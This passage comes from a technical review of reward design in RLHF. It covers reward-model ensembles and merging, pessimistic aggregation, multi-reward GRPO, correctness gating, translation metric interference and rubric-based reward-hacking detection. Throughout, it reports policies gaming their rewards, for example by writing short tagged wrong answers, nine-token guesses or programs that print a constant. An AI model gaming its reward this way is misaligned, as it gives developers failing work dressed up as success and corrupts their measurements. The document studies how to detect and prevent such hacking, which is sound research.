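| Bias that every run learns | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the merged model reproduced far fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble of scores did. It was also more accurate on unfamiliar summaries, though by less than a percentage point in the pair of models they plot. Merging has the familiar limit shown in the last row of the table, and they acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the merged model probably will too. Merging also removes most of the weight from a valuable signal that few runs learn.

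In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with six merged reward models beat the starting model on 99.8% of prompts and a policy trained with the best single reward model on 79.4%. Merging ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the training data, so the win rates would not reveal its own biases. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is also limited because, to save computation, Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two models. Merging the parameters of two models also worked better than averaging the scores of two.

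Merging has two other drawbacks. A merged model returns only one score, so disagreement between its members can't be penalised. Its members must also share their pretraining, which rules out the diversity in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the diversity inside one model. They copy part of each layer of a language model eight times. These copies, called experts, start out identical and become different during training. One expert handles every token, while a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training, they merge the eight experts in each layer into one:

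Θ = αΘ₀ + Σ g_e Θ_e

Here Θ₀ holds the parameters of the shared expert, whose weight α is 0.75. The other seven experts have weights g_e that add up to 0.25 and are learned in a short extra round of training on 1,000 preference pairs.

With six routed experts per token, the merged model takes as long to score a batch as a single reward model (382 milliseconds), while an ensemble of four takes 1,544 milliseconds. Training the merged model takes about two hours, compared with one for a single model and four for the ensemble. Fu and Xue used each kind of reward to train a policy with 1.1 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the results.

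| Rival policy's reward | UMM-RM wins | Ties | UMM-RM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Mean of four | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Penalised mean of four | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Minimum of four | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

UMM-RM beat the mean by the smallest margin and the minimum by the largest, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues' results would suggest. With four routed experts, it lost to the mean (11.8% wins, 17.1% losses) but still beat the two cautious rules.

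The single reward model was a weak baseline, choosing the more helpful of two responses only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The mean of four was right 55.0% of the time, and UMM-RM 57.6%. Reward hacking still occurred with UMM-RM. Scores from a gold model with 13 billion parameters declined after their peak, though they stayed well above those for the single model. With six routed experts and no merging, the gold score generally kept rising throughout training, so merging may have reduced robustness in exchange for speed.

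### The price of caution

Suppose response B in the first example is an elegant but unusual proof. Two reward models score it highly, while the other two were trained on nothing like it and score it low. Both cautious rules reject it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes the general problem that too much pessimism underestimates high-quality policies, so training excludes them.

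Taking the minimum or penalising disagreement can also waste information. If four members make independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the minimum has an error variance of 0.49σ², against 0.25σ² for the mean, which makes it about as reliable as averaging two members. Under the same conditions, the variance of the scores is independent of both their mean and the response's quality, so subtracting it only adds noise to the ranking. A penalty helps when errors are larger on some responses than on others, because selecting by score tends to pick the responses with large errors, and disagreement helps to identify them.

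A harsh evaluator can dominate the combined score under both cautious rules. Suppose the first member scores every response to this prompt 3 points lower than before. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so this shift leaves the member's preference probabilities unchanged.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.25 | −1.0 | 0.40 |
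| B | 1.0, 3.8, 0.6, 1.2 | 1.65 | 0.6 | 0.86 |

B now wins under both cautious rules, although every member prefers the same response as before, by the same margin. B's lead under the mean is still 0.4. If one member's scores are always the lowest, taking the minimum means training on that member alone, including its errors. The same can happen if the members measure different qualities and one quality is harder to score well on.

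Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the reward model's loss, 0.01 · (r(c) + r(d))², which pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes a similar correction for DPO. It trains several policies on different parts of the data, computes the reward that each policy implies, and shifts those rewards to a common zero before taking the minimum.

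The penalised mean also needs a suitable λ. In the first example, B stays ahead of A until λ reaches 0.17. Once λ passes 1.04, B falls below a response that all four members score 0. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked, but their reward models all came from the same training procedure and had similar scales. If every score doubles, the mean doubles while the variance quadruples, so keeping the same ranking requires halving λ. Subtracting the standard deviation, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the standard deviation doubles too.

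A penalty that is too strong can teach a policy to avoid risk. *RLNVR* (2025) reports a case where the penalties came from separate rules against repetition, echoing and similar faults, not from a measure of disagreement. Together, these penalties outweighed the usual positive rewards of 0.1 to 0.8, and the model learned to echo its prompts and other familiar text. The developers restored the balance by cutting the penalties by 60% to 75%.

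## When a combined reward favours the easiest evaluator

Reward-model ensembles guard against errors in individual evaluators, but a combined reward can fail even when every score is accurate. If the scores measure different qualities, a policy can raise their total by improving whichever is easiest to improve while getting worse at the one the designers care about most.

### A rising total and falling accuracy

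Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed a combined reward favouring the easiest evaluator within five training steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems using GRPO with groups of eight, and added up three rewards with equal weights. The first was for a correct final answer, and the second was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The third, for length, stayed at its maximum up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000.

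Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, because the policy was learning to write short, properly tagged wrong answers. Its average accuracy on three sets of test problems was 55.9% before training and 37.5% after.

This happens partly because GRPO gives equal advantages to responses with equal summed scores. An overlong correct answer with no tags therefore gets the same advantage as an overlong wrong answer with perfect tags. But the total push towards a kind of response also depends on how often the policy writes it. If tagged wrong answers are five times as common as untagged correct ones, they get five times the total push.

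The effect then reinforces itself, because as correct answers become rarer, more groups contain none, and those groups carry no information about correctness. If all problems were equally hard, 9% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% at an accuracy of 0.090.

The policy got stuck on the shortcut, which earns a total reward of 2, although a correct, tagged solution of up to 2,800 tokens earns 3. How easily this happens depends on the model and the algorithm. With the same equal weights, DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. Qwen3-4B ended at 52.5% when Yuan and colleagues used GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, and at 54.3% with PPO. The PPO policy learned the format much less thoroughly, which may be why it kept more of its accuracy.

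A similar failure appeared when they trained models to answer questions with citations. On ELI5, a data set of long-form questions, training with equal weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example, the source passages named Rob Davies as the answer, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry without naming him. On a second data set, ASQA, both scores rose.

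### Why equal treatment ends at the easy reward

In other cases the total reward does favour the shortcut. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study this in *Multi-Reward Hacking* with a small model of training. Suppose a policy can approach a problem in two ways and is rewarded for correctness and brevity.

- The easy strategy is to answer at once. It always earns the brevity reward, and with probability η it earns both.
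- The hard strategy is to work the problem out. It earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns only the correctness reward with probability s, and nothing with probability 1 − s.

The aggregation rule treats the two rewards alike. The combined reward is b for earning neither, m for earning either one alone and h for earning both, with b < m ≤ h. A plain sum has b = 0, m = 1 and h = 2. The proof that GRPO ends at the easy strategy has four steps.

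1. Compare the rewards. Both strategies earn h with probability η. In the remaining cases the easy one always earns m, while the hard one earns m with probability s and b otherwise. The easy strategy's average lead is (1 − η)(1 − s)(m − b), which is positive whenever η and s are below 1.
2. Turn rewards into advantages. With the rest of the group fixed, a higher reward never gives a response a lower advantage. The easy strategy's average advantage, A_E, is therefore larger than the hard strategy's, A_H.
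3. Use the fact that advantages in a group sum to zero. If p is the current probability of the easy strategy, then pA_E + (1 − p)A_H = 0. Since A_E is the larger of the two, it must be positive and A_H must be negative.
4. Follow the update. With step size α, the average GRPO update changes the log-odds of the easy strategy by α[pA_E − (1 − p)A_H] = 2αpA_E. This is positive, so p rises at every step. While p remains below any chosen level, such as 0.99, the steps can't become arbitrarily small, so p eventually passes that level.

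The result doesn't depend on where the policy starts. Li, Woo and colleagues prove it for a fuller model with a third strategy that receives no reward, where the hard strategy can become more likely at first. In one calculation with s = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the policy began with 45% of its probability on the hard strategy and 5% on the easy one. The hard strategy's probability rose for a while, then fell, and after about 10,000 updates the easy strategy had 99%.

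Whether this outcome is a failure depends on what the designers want. Suppose a correct answer is worth w_P to them and a brief one w_A, and the policy solves a fraction s of problems when it uses the hard strategy. The hard strategy is better only if s · w_P > w_A. If correctness is worth twice as much as brevity but the policy solves only 40% of problems, s · w_P is 0.8 times w_A, so the quick guess is better. If only correctness matters, the hard strategy is better whenever s is above zero.

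The model also assumes that s is fixed and that neither strategy earns both rewards more often than the other. In real training, s can rise as the policy gets better at the task, and the policy may discover responses that reliably earn both rewards. The proof therefore applies to tasks on which the policy has little room to improve, or on which correctness and the easy reward usually conflict.

### Why a small weight may not help

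Under GRPO, giving the easy reward a small weight, w, while leaving the weight on correctness at 1, can have no effect on the hardest prompts. If half of a group earns only the easy reward and the other half earns nothing, the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever w is, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A reward of 0.001 then pushes the policy as hard as a reward of 1. The weight does matter when the group contains a correct answer. With w = 0.1, if one response in a group of eight is correct, three earn only the easy reward and four earn nothing, the correct response gets an advantage of 2.62 and those with only the easy reward get −0.20. The danger therefore lies in groups with no correct answers, which make up 66% of groups of eight when the policy solves a problem on 5% of its attempts.

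Li, Woo and colleagues modelled a case in which no response can earn both rewards, and calculated how small the weight on the easy reward must be for training to end at the hard strategy. The table gives the largest weight at which it still did.

| Success rate s | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, policy starts mostly on the hard strategy | GRPO, policy starts mostly on the easy strategy |
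|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any below 1 | any below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises the largest acceptable weight when the task is easy and lowers it when the task is hard. Without the division, any weight below s is small enough, however hard the task is. A training set contains problems of varying difficulty, so one weight has to suit them all.

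Li, Woo and colleagues got mixed results when they trained Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for a negative number. The second reward imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the true answers are negative. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, every weight they tried on the second reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, led to nearly 100% negative answers and accuracy of 2% to 3%. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse. A 4-billion-parameter model avoided it with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers. It solved 61.6% of problems within four attempts, against 63.4% when trained on correctness alone, and its share of negative answers stayed normal. The larger model probably had fewer groups without a correct answer.

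When the second reward was for brevity, the same weights failed at both sizes. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards raised final accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%, still below the untrained model's accuracy.

### Weights that follow the rewards

A weight that is right at the start of training may be wrong once the policy has mastered the easy rewards. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalculate the weights as training proceeds, with a method they call adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP). For each reward i it keeps a running average μ_i, a standard deviation σ_i and a recent change Δ_i, and turns them into three factors:

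shortfall: S_i = softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μ_i))

volatility: V_i = 1 + λσ_i/μ_i

progress: P_i = softplus(−k_pΔ_i)

Here μ̄ is the mean of all the running averages, softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth function that is always positive, and k_s, k_p and λ are constants (5, 5 and 1 for mathematics). The three factors are large for a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot for its size, or has stopped improving. Each reward's weight is the product of its factors, rescaled so that the K weights average 1:

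w_i = K · S_iV_iP_i / Σ S_jV_jP_j

Suppose three pass-or-fail scores hold steady at 0.2 for accuracy and 0.95 for both format and length. The weights are then 2.78 for accuracy and 0.11 for each of the others. A wrong answer that is short and tagged earns 0.22, while a correct one that is untagged and too long earns 2.78. With equal weights, the wrong answer would earn 2 and the correct one 1.

The results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the three mathematics test sets, were as follows.

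| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed at 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The policy trained with adaptive weights had the highest accuracy but the lowest equally weighted mean score of any trained policy. A developer who chose by that mean would have passed over the most accurate policy. Its format and length scores were lower partly because, on hard problems, it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens and never closed its tags.

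The gain over the untrained model was 4.8 points, and some of it may be luck. The results come from single runs, and one of the three test sets, AIME, has only 30 different problems. The 60.7% also came from the best of the settings tried, the worst of which scored 54.5%. Every setting beat equal weights by a wide margin, so the evidence that they prevent collapse is much stronger than the evidence that they improve on the starting model. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a policy on accuracy alone, so we can't tell how much, if at all, the format and length rewards reduced accuracy. The effect was larger on ELI5, where Llama-3.1-8B's correctness score rose to 65.3 and its citation score to 77.0.

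AMRP doesn't account for which reward matters most. It helped in these experiments because accuracy, the important reward, was also the one that lagged. If the format rule had been so strict that almost no response could satisfy it, the same formulas would have moved weight from accuracy to format. Designers can multiply the weights by fixed priorities they choose. With priorities of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, accuracy was about the same (60.2%).

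### Constraints in place of weights

Another approach is to decide how much of each reward is enough. Gao and colleagues had found that true quality rises with the training reward up to a peak and then falls. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the reward's value at that peak its proxy point, and train the policy to reach that value without going past it.

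One study trained GPT-2 on everyday conversations using two rewards. One was METEOR, a text metric that compares a reply with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The average of several other text metrics stood in for true quality. Training on either reward alone made this average rise and then fall. Because the rewards are correlated, training on one also changes the other, so the best combination of reward values differed from the two values at which the average peaked when each reward was used alone.

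To hold each reward near its target, they use Lagrange multipliers, which act as weights that training adjusts. If v_i is the average of reward i, θ_i its target and v_0 a main objective, the problem is

max over policies, min over μ_i ≥ 0, of v_0 + Σ μ_i(v_i − θ_i)

Here μ_i denotes a multiplier, not a running average. Each multiplier grows while its reward is below the target and shrinks towards zero once the reward passes it. A multiplier that can't go negative can stop pushing a reward up, but it can't push the reward back down. Pushing it down requires an equality constraint, which allows negative multipliers. In two of their versions, the main objective is to stay close to the starting model, so the policy changes only as much as it must to reach the targets.

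Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraints improved the quality measure, but finding the targets for those constraints requires some access to true quality. Their first method trains several policies, records the rewards and quality during training, and fits a surface to find where quality peaks. The second searches for the peak during a single run. Both methods require a trusted check that can score responses repeatedly during training, and a developer who has one might also consider using it as a reward.

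### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

A simpler rule follows from the proof. The easy strategy wins because a response can earn something without being correct, so Li, Woo and colleagues remove that possibility. With P for the primary reward and A for the secondary one, both 0 or 1, their reward is

P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

They set λ to 1, which gives the last column of this table.

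| Response | Average of the two rewards | Minimum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correct nor brief | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A brief wrong answer can no longer have a positive advantage, because no response in the group scores lower. In a group without correct answers, every reward is zero and the policy doesn't change. The two-strategy model now favours the hard strategy instead of the easy one. The hard strategy has an average lead of (1 − η)s/(1 + λ), so training converges to it for any s above zero and any positive λ, provided that η is below 1.

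In the main test, answers under 200 tokens earned the secondary reward, and responses were limited to 512 tokens. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,498 held-out problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems the policy solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Both correct and under 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
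| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Every rule that included brevity, except the gate, produced a policy that wrote a nine-token answer with no working. These guesses were right about a fifth of the time. They beat the untrained model only because that model kept hitting the 512-token limit.

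The sum and the minimum failed for different reasons. The policy trained on the sum did score higher on the sum than the gated policy (1.21 against 1.14), because it was brief every time, though correct only 20.7% of the time. The policy trained on the minimum scored lower than the gated policy even on the minimum, which rewards only answers that are both correct and brief. It produced such answers 20.5% of the time, against 33.2% for the gated policy. Because the minimum gives no reward for a correct answer that is too long, the policy had no reason to learn to solve problems first and shorten the solutions later. Guessing was probably the quickest way to earn any reward.

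The test of constraints is less conclusive. Li, Woo and colleagues required at least half of the responses to be brief and adjusted the weight on brevity to meet that target. Once most responses were brief, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps. The policy then trained on correctness alone, but it never stopped guessing. Because the constraint set only a minimum, it could not push brevity back down, whereas an equality constraint could have. They also did not try the more natural arrangement of requiring a minimum accuracy and rewarding brevity subject to that.

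A KL penalty did no better. With a coefficient of 0.01 the policy collapsed as before, and with a coefficient of 1 it hardly learned anything.

The gated policy's shorter answers were also less accurate. On single attempts, 43.8% were correct, compared with 50.3% for the policy rewarded for correctness alone. Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to accuracy in the smaller model. When the second reward was for negative answers, which rarely coincide with correct ones, the gate barely reduced accuracy (0.632 against 0.634).

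Programming tasks gave similar results. One secondary reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, and models trained on the sum learned to write fast programs that didn't work. The 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 was 0.350 with the sum, 0.593 with correctness alone and 0.595 with the gate. Programs from the gated model also ran about 11% faster than those from the model trained on correctness alone. On one problem, the policy trained on the sum printed a constant without reading the input, while the gated policy replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data.

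### How far the results extend

Most of these secondary rewards are artificial. No developer would reward negative answers on purpose, and a 200-token limit is severe for problems that the policy otherwise solves in 310 tokens. The models have between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters, and Li, Woo and colleagues compared only three rewards at the largest size. Training on the sum still failed at that size. With the reward for negative answers, the 30-billion-parameter policy trained on the sum kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4% accuracy. Good accuracy halfway through a run may therefore not rule out a later collapse. With the reward for brevity, the accuracy of the policy trained on the sum fluctuated and ended at 57.9%, against 66.3% for the gate and 70.8% for correctness alone.

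Gating had a less clear advantage with Llama models. When the second reward was for brevity, several other rules kept accuracy between 55% and 62%, because the policies trained with them learned to reason within the length limit instead of guessing. The constraint method also stayed above 60%. Gating reached 65.7% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.7% with the 8-billion-parameter one, well below the 76.6% that both models achieved when rewarded for correctness alone.

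Experiments with more realistic rewards support the same conclusion, though less dramatically. Liu and colleagues also tried giving their length reward only for correct answers. Compared with giving it for every short answer, this raised accuracy with GDPO by 4.6 points on AIME and by one or two points on two of the other four benchmarks. With ordinary GRPO, it raised accuracy by 3.1 points on AIME but lowered it by about a point on three of the others. Gating the reward this way also made the weights work as intended. Reducing the weight on length now steadily increased the share of overlong answers, which it had not done before.

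Developers of agents, which use tools over many steps, have arrived at similar rules. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent whose reward added correctness to four scores for good behaviour, such as avoiding redundant steps. The behaviour points were often easier to get, so the policy could neglect correctness. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) presents a medical search agent with 30 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, models tended to force out an answer, even a wrong one, before they ran out of space, in order to get the format reward. The developers switched to a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 otherwise.

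*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a model that had to answer correctly in the language of the question. Its developers first summed the rewards for correctness and language, then continued training with a reward gated on correctness. The gated phase started from the policy trained in the first phase, so the two phases aren't a controlled comparison.

Gating makes rewards rarer. If a policy almost never succeeds at the primary task, most groups provide no learning signal, even for the format. But partial credit can also slow learning by drawing the policy towards partly correct responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case with two constraints in which rewarding only fully correct outputs can speed up learning of both.

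### Choosing the primary reward

A gate needs a primary reward. The choice is obvious for mathematics and programming, but Li, Woo and colleagues also propose a way to make it automatically. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then pick the reward whose copy has moved least from the starting model. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, such as nine-token answers to hard problems.

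The measure is the KL divergence per token, calculated on text that the trained copy writes:

drift = average over the copy's tokens of log(π_copy / π_start)

The measured drift depends on which model wrote the text. The starting model hardly ever writes a nine-token answer, so a comparison on its responses would barely detect the new habit. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the brevity reward, drift on the copies' text was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, but on the starting model's text it was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness. Across the eight combinations of model and task in the main tests, the secondary reward caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness, so the method chose correctness every time.

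Choosing the reward that causes the least drift could easily go wrong in other settings. In the simplified model, a fully trained copy's drift is −log of the probability that the starting model already behaved in the rewarded way. If 95% of the starting model's responses are polite and 20% are correct, the drift is 0.05 for politeness and 1.61 for correctness, so politeness becomes the primary reward. A broken evaluator that gives every response the same score would cause no drift, so the test would choose it over both. Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what the designers want. The test is more useful for flagging rewards that cause a lot of drift than for showing that the remaining one deserves trust.

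### When no reward deserves that trust

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the primary reward might come from a language-model judge of overall quality. Gating the secondary rewards on that judge's score would stop the policy from collecting easy points for format or brevity, but it would also make the policy's entire reward depend on the judge's errors. If the judge overrates confident answers, confident wrong answers pass the gate and earn the secondary rewards as well. Gating therefore fixes the problem of unequal difficulty, but the policy can still exploit the flaws of a single evaluator.

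It makes sense to combine scores for the same quality differently from scores for separate qualities. Developers could average several evaluators' scores for the primary quality, which reduces the errors the evaluators don't share, and add secondary rewards only when that average passes a threshold. None of these experiments tested this combination. Developers would also need to choose the threshold carefully, because a policy that has just reached it gains more from the secondary rewards than from further improvement in the primary quality.

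Some qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, have no natural order of priority, and Li, Woo and colleagues leave the case of several primary rewards to future work. The log-sigmoid transform described earlier suits graded scores, because it rewards a response for being acceptable in every respect. It makes no difference for pass-or-fail scores, because each transformed score has only two possible values. The total rises by the same amount for each test passed, so GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from a plain sum. Li, Woo and colleagues confirmed that runs using the transform on pass-or-fail scores collapse like the others.

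The danger is smaller when the scores tend to rise together. Yuan and colleagues trained models on three closely correlated scores from ArmoRM, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Equal weights raised Qwen3-4B's average from 57.9 to 78.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 79.5. By ArmoRM's scores, no quality was sacrificed for another, though the gains may include some reward hacking because ArmoRM supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. Developers can check for such a sacrifice by plotting each score separately during training. In the mathematics run, the total alone would have looked like rapid progress between steps 35 and 40.

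## Evidence from language-model judges, rubrics and translation metrics

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. trained policies on ensembles of reward models and saw less over-optimization than with a single reward model. There are fewer experiments on panels of language-model judges, rubric checkers and text metrics, and many of them lack something needed for a fair comparison.

A fair test compares optimizing against one evaluator with optimizing against several, using the same prompts, the same number of responses per prompt, and the same number of updates. People or held-out evaluators then score both results. The single evaluator should be the best member of the panel, since a developer could use that one alone. Both runs should continue long enough to show any decline, because Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose before they fell. The test should also account for cost, since the money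 spent on three judges might buy one better judge.

Grading a trained model with the same evaluator that supplied its reward can make training look more successful than it was. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash supplied the training reward and graded the result, and the number of perfect scores on 81 prompts rose from 21 to 30. With GPT-5.4 mini as the grader, the number rose only from 25 to 26, but that comparison used newly generated responses, so chance may explain part of the gap between the two gains. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a safer design, in which a stronger model that wasn't used in training grades the trained policies.

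### Translation metrics that grade their own choices

Machine translation has the longest record of this problem, because researchers have often used the same metrics to build and grade systems. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025). It is direct when researchers use a metric to choose among finished translations, and indirect when they use it in training, for example to select the data.

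To study the indirect kind, they trained four copies of the small model Gemma-2B, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked one set at random and used a different metric to select each of the other three. In translation from English into Chinese, each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. CometKiwi, for instance, scored its own model at 73.0 and xCOMET's at 68.5, while xCOMET scored the same two models at 73.2 and 74.8. By most metrics, filtering beat random selection, but it was impossible to tell from the scores which filter was best.

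Direct interference had stronger effects. Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a form of best-of-K selection. The model writes K translations, a metric scores each one against the others as if they were reference translations, and the method selects the one with the highest average score. Pombal and colleagues applied it to 20 candidates from Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, and compared it with greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable token at every step.

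| How the system chose its Chinese translation | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| Highest average COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| Highest average BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.2 points and lowered chrF, which counts shared character sequences, by 3.5. The score from CometKiwi, a closely related metric that was not used to choose the translations, also rose, so a researcher who used it as the held-out evaluator would have reported an improvement.

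Comparing individual translations helps show how much of that improvement was real. When a larger Tower model replaced the smaller one, with no metric involved, chrF and COMET agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. Using COMET to choose the translations lowered agreement to about 63%, and translations whose chrF hadn't changed gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Between two ordinary systems, a gap that size would mean people preferred the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Human ratings of other translations showed a similar distortion. Using a language-model judge to choose translations also inflates that judge's scores. When Prometheus 2 was used to choose translations from Chinese, its average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

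The proposed correction, MintAdjust, estimates the COMET score a translation would have received if it hadn't been selected using COMET. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations that weren't selected using any metric. Its predictions replace the inflated scores. If a translation's scores on the other metrics are ordinary, its adjusted COMET score is ordinary too, however high the original was.

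Pombal and colleagues tested the MintAdjust correction on WMT24, a translation competition in which a version of Tower-v2 used COMET to choose its output. That system came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. On a measure of agreement with human rankings, where 1 is perfect, MintAdjust and uncorrected COMET both scored 0.828. In comparisons with the strongest rival systems, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. The best variant of MintAdjust reached 0.866 on the full set, but they found it by trying several on the test data. xCOMET and MetricX each scored about 0.82, so replacing COMET with another single metric didn't help either. MintAdjust has to rely on other metrics, which share some of COMET's errors.

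### Ensembles of metrics, judged by people

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) came closer to a fair test in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They generated 128 translations of each passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected one using either a single metric or an ensemble of metrics. Human raters then marked errors in the selected translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The same rater marked every version of a given passage.

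In the most successful ensemble, each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the one with the best average rank was chosen. Ranks can be averaged even when the metrics use different scales. The ensemble mixed trained metrics, such as MetricX and COMET, with simpler ones that count overlapping words. Over all six language pairs, its translations had significantly better error scores than those from greedy decoding (p < 0.001). Using a single metric generally brought no improvement. In Chinese-to-English translation, raters judged the translations chosen using MetricX alone to be significantly worse, although other trained metrics scored them as better.

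The raters' average error scores for two of the language pairs (lower is better) suggest that the variety of metrics matters more than how many are used. In the "two MetricX versions" column, one version of the metric cut the 128 candidates to 32 and another selected from those.

| Text | Greedy | MetricX | Two MetricX versions | Broad ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, into German | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
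| User reviews, into German | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| Social media, into German | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| Speech, into German | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| News, from Chinese | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| User reviews, from Chinese | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| Manuals, from Chinese | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

The broad ensemble beat greedy decoding on five of the seven kinds of text, MetricX alone did so on three, and the two related metrics did so on two. Each kind of text accounts for only some of the 400 passages, so the result for any one kind is weak evidence.

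An ensemble can help avoid mistranslations. In one example, a Chinese seller says an item hasn't been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or xCOMET gave a fluent translation in which the seller has run out of stock. CometKiwi and COMET scored that version lower than the greedy translation, and selecting with the ensemble gave "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon."

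This is good but limited evidence for combining evaluators in selection. Only one person rated each translation, and the ensemble with the clearest gain was one of several that the raters assessed. Running that ensemble also took more compute than running a single metric, which already needs about 16,000 comparisons to choose among 128 candidates. Kovacs and colleagues didn't train a policy, and training would have created many more opportunities to exploit errors that the metrics share.

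### A weak and a strong checker for the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to detect reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubric scores from a single judge, called the verifier. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

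To track what the policy had just learned, every 25 updates they listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of these criteria, weighted by their value in the rubric, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria are worth 10 points and all three members reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

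| Subject | Weak verifier, start | Weak verifier, end | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
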